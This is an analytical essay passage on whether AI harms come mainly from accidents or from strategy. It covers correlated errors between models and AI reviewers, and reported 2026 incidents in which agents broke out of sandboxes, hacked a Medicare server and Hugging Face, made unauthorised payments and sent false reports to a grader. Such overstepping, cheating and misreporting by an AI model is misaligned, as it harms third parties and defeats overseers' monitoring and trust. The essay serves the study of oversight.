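The opposite case starts from the volume of failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, predicts that failures will keep expanding as AI systems become more capable and reach more people. Some kinds of failure appear only in the full variety of real use, so testing before release can't find them all. Sheahan does not rank accidents above attacks, but Hägele and colleagues come closer to doing so when they predict that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

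Rare misbehaviour can still produce many cases when agents run at high volume. According to AI News, OpenAI used a monitoring system built on GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of coding agent runs inside the company. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, including getting around restrictions and concealing uncertainty, each affected less than 1% of the traffic, but even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 cases in 10 million runs. The system found no scheming or sabotage in real use, although both occur in artificial tests.

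Many errors may still do little harm in total, because most are minor. A stronger objection, from Shah and colleagues, is that ordinary engineering can control mistakes. A company can test a system, have someone review its output and prevent it from taking irreversible actions. If people expand a model's use only as fast as these precautions allow, use need not grow faster than reliability. But combining precautions works well only if they fail at different times.

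### Failures that strike together

If an agent makes an error in 1% of tasks and an independent reviewer misses 1% of errors, 100 errors per million tasks get through. But many companies use a second language model as the reviewer, and it may have the same blind spots as the first. Suppose an older agent makes an error in 1% of tasks and its reviewer misses 10% of them, so 1,000 errors per million tasks get through. Suppose a newer agent makes an error in 0.25% of tasks, but its reviewer shares so many of its blind spots that it misses 60% of them. Then 1,500 errors per million tasks get through, even though the newer agent makes a quarter as many errors.

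Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether mistakes overlap more as models improve. Their measure builds on an older one called error consistency:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy are both wrong on 6% of questions, they are both right on 86%, and their observed agreement is 92%. That is 10 points above the expected agreement, out of a possible 18, so *k* is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance produces.

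Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each option, not just its top choice. They then sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, which stands in for scale here, and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

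The overlap also affects how models grade each other. When a large Qwen model judged answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, graded with a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

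*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer model from another company is therefore weak protection against shared errors, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues.

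Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute the baseline behind both studies. Two students who think differently still tend to fail the same hard exam questions. When Jo and colleagues gave each question its own difficulty in the baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and took this as a sign that difficulty was not the main cause.

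Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real overlap, because researchers have to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If a group of similar models all fail a question for a shared reason, the question looks hard. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, and those models appeared uncorrelated. The correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They could not determine which explanation was right for the HELM data.

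An AI reviewer may miss an error because it is similar to the model that made it, or because the case is hard for any model. The error gets through either way, so the dispute over the cause matters less to someone relying on the reviewer than it may seem. The cause does affect the remedy, since using a more varied set of models helps only when similarity is the problem.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The agents used various models and three programming languages, and each version ran on the same million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

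Redundancy still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 cases, while three versions voting failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have failed on less than one case in the million. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

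Shared errors can also make accidents happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a system with a 1% chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have a failure each day, and the others can help them. If every system depends on one model with one blind spot, all 1,000 may fail on the same day, once every 100 days on average. Cutting the rate to 0.25% would reduce this to once every 400 days, but all 1,000 may still fail together. At a given error rate, the average number of failures is the same whether they are independent or shared, so an error curve can't distinguish the two cases.

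Correlation between models' errors is therefore the best reply to the argument that ordinary engineering will keep mistakes in check. But it doesn't show that accidents will dominate, because attackers can also exploit a shared blind spot, and a trick that works on one model may work on many.

### When a capable system has an accident

Some observers reject the division between accidents and strategic capability. Their main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says the episode combined two familiar trends: models have found odd ways to cheat on tests for years, and they have recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. A model with those hacking skills can cheat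 by stealing the answer key from another company, which a weaker model could not do.

On this view, greater capability makes accidents more severe rather than less frequent. Transformer likewise describes the agents as going to extremes for a narrow goal, like a student who would do anything to pass an exam, and calls the result a textbook loss of control.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, rejects the reply that the agents simply did what they were told. He argues in Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Alexander accepts that the agents were in some sense following an instruction, but argues that misalignment was always going to take this form.

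A better objection is that the division still helps in choosing a remedy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. If so, stronger isolation, monitoring and grading would have helped a lot, but a model that hides its aims would call for different defences. The companies' own explanations also sound like ordinary accidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies blamed small operational mistakes, which left agents with internet access, and tasks so hard that the agents resorted to cheating. Many other errors, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, involve no hacking skill and fit the old category well.

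#### The Medicare breach

Another incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it retrieved public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics website.

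In a later email, OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or deleted anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

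Some experts doubted at first that this was hacking. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that the website's code directed visitors to a page with no login. The text of OpenAI's email became public a few days later, and it describes more than opening an unprotected page. Still, a badly configured website and a resourceful agent could both have contributed.

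The time it took to notice the breach matters for the expected-harm calculation. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Agency staff read the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. A thief would have had almost three months before the agency knew. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

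#### Error, strategy or both

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The table compares the Medicare breach with three of the cases Forlini describes.

| Incident | What the agent did | Doubts reported from its written reasoning |
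|---|---|---|
| Hospital statistics, June | Got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds | Questioned several times whether this was ethical |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | Made a payment from a wallet that its testers had not given it | Questioned its permission, then decided the funds were "effectively abandoned" |
| Medicare website, June | Made the server carry out its instructions | None |
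| Automated grader, October | Tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation | None |

The hospital and Medicare break-ins were accidents in the older sense, because nobody at OpenAI intended them. But they also took strategic skill, since the agents had to outmanoeuvre a computer system, and they helped the agents with their tasks. That makes them different from unintended errors like a made-up birthday. The wallet case took much less skill, because the wallet's details were public. There, the agent misjudged what it was allowed to do.

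The agents' written doubts in the hospital and wallet cases suggest that they recognised a possible limit and went ahead anyway. In Shah and colleagues' terms, that points to misalignment rather than an honest mistake. The grader's false reports look most like deception, but confusion is hard to rule out without access to its reasoning.

Training may have encouraged some of this behaviour. In the hospital case, another AI model graded the agent's work and did not consistently flag the break-in. Forlini quotes Bengio's explanation of the Hugging Face incident, that a scoring program which doesn't detect cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely next time. This is the flawed-objective problem from "Random and systematic error", and a more capable agent can exploit it in more ways. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and blocked its models from the live internet during training and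 evaluation.

These cases support the argument that capability can make accidents worse, at least for agents with tools and internet access. They provide little evidence of how common such accidents are. OpenAI's page lists only misalignment, so ordinary hallucinations could not appear on it, however much harm they did.

### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases might seem to offer a direct way to rank the risks, but each one counts something different.

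| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure page, October 2026 | Misaligned behaviour by its own agents | 19 |
| METR's assessment, May 2026 | Agents at leading companies knowingly overstepping instructions | 44 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, October 2025 to March 2026 | Scheming-related incidents in transcripts that people shared on X | 698 |
| AI Incident Database, March 2026 | Reported harms and near misses involving AI | 1,361 |

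80,000 Hours, which describes METR's count, thinks that other incidents probably remain unpublished. The total for the AI Incident Database comes from the EverythingThreads newsletter *A provider published its internal alignment-monitoring dashboard. Take the gift* (2026). The newsletter also mentions legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases with hallucinated citations, which was growing by five or six cases a day. There are far more entries for invented citations than for rogue agents. But courts publish their decisions and opposing lawyers check citations, so these errors are more likely to be discovered than, for example, a false claim in a private email.

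Successful strategic harm may be even harder to count. People persuaded by a covert chatbot don't know there is anything to report, and victims of a hack often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. A database can therefore miss the most effective cases.

Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company did not disclose the edits because they resembled incidents it had already shared. Leaving out similar incidents is reasonable when choosing examples to study, but it makes the published count too low. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers also found more affected websites than OpenAI had described in detail. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws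 passed so far in the US would not cover such events. A company that searches its records and publishes the results can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

Growth in the counts is just as hard to interpret. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that incidents in the transcripts from X rose 4.9-fold in six months. If three times as many people were using agents and each was 1.6 times as likely to post about a strange result, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour. The 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the roughly 180,000 transcripts, but this percentage doesn't measure how often incidents occur in ordinary use, because people tend to share surprising conversations.

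Publication dates can also create a false trend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework in September, and more followed in October. A graph by publication date would show misbehaviour rising in the autumn, although most of the cases came from May and June. Australia's planned penalties for companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents rapidly could raise the number of reported incidents again, even if agents misbehave no more often than before.

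A useful incident rate would need a fixed definition of an incident, a duty to report and a denominator, such as the number of agent runs. The OpenAI review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so the company has at least part of that denominator. Dividing the 19 published cases by that number of runs would still be meaningless, because one case can involve many runs and nobody outside the company knows how many cases the review missed.
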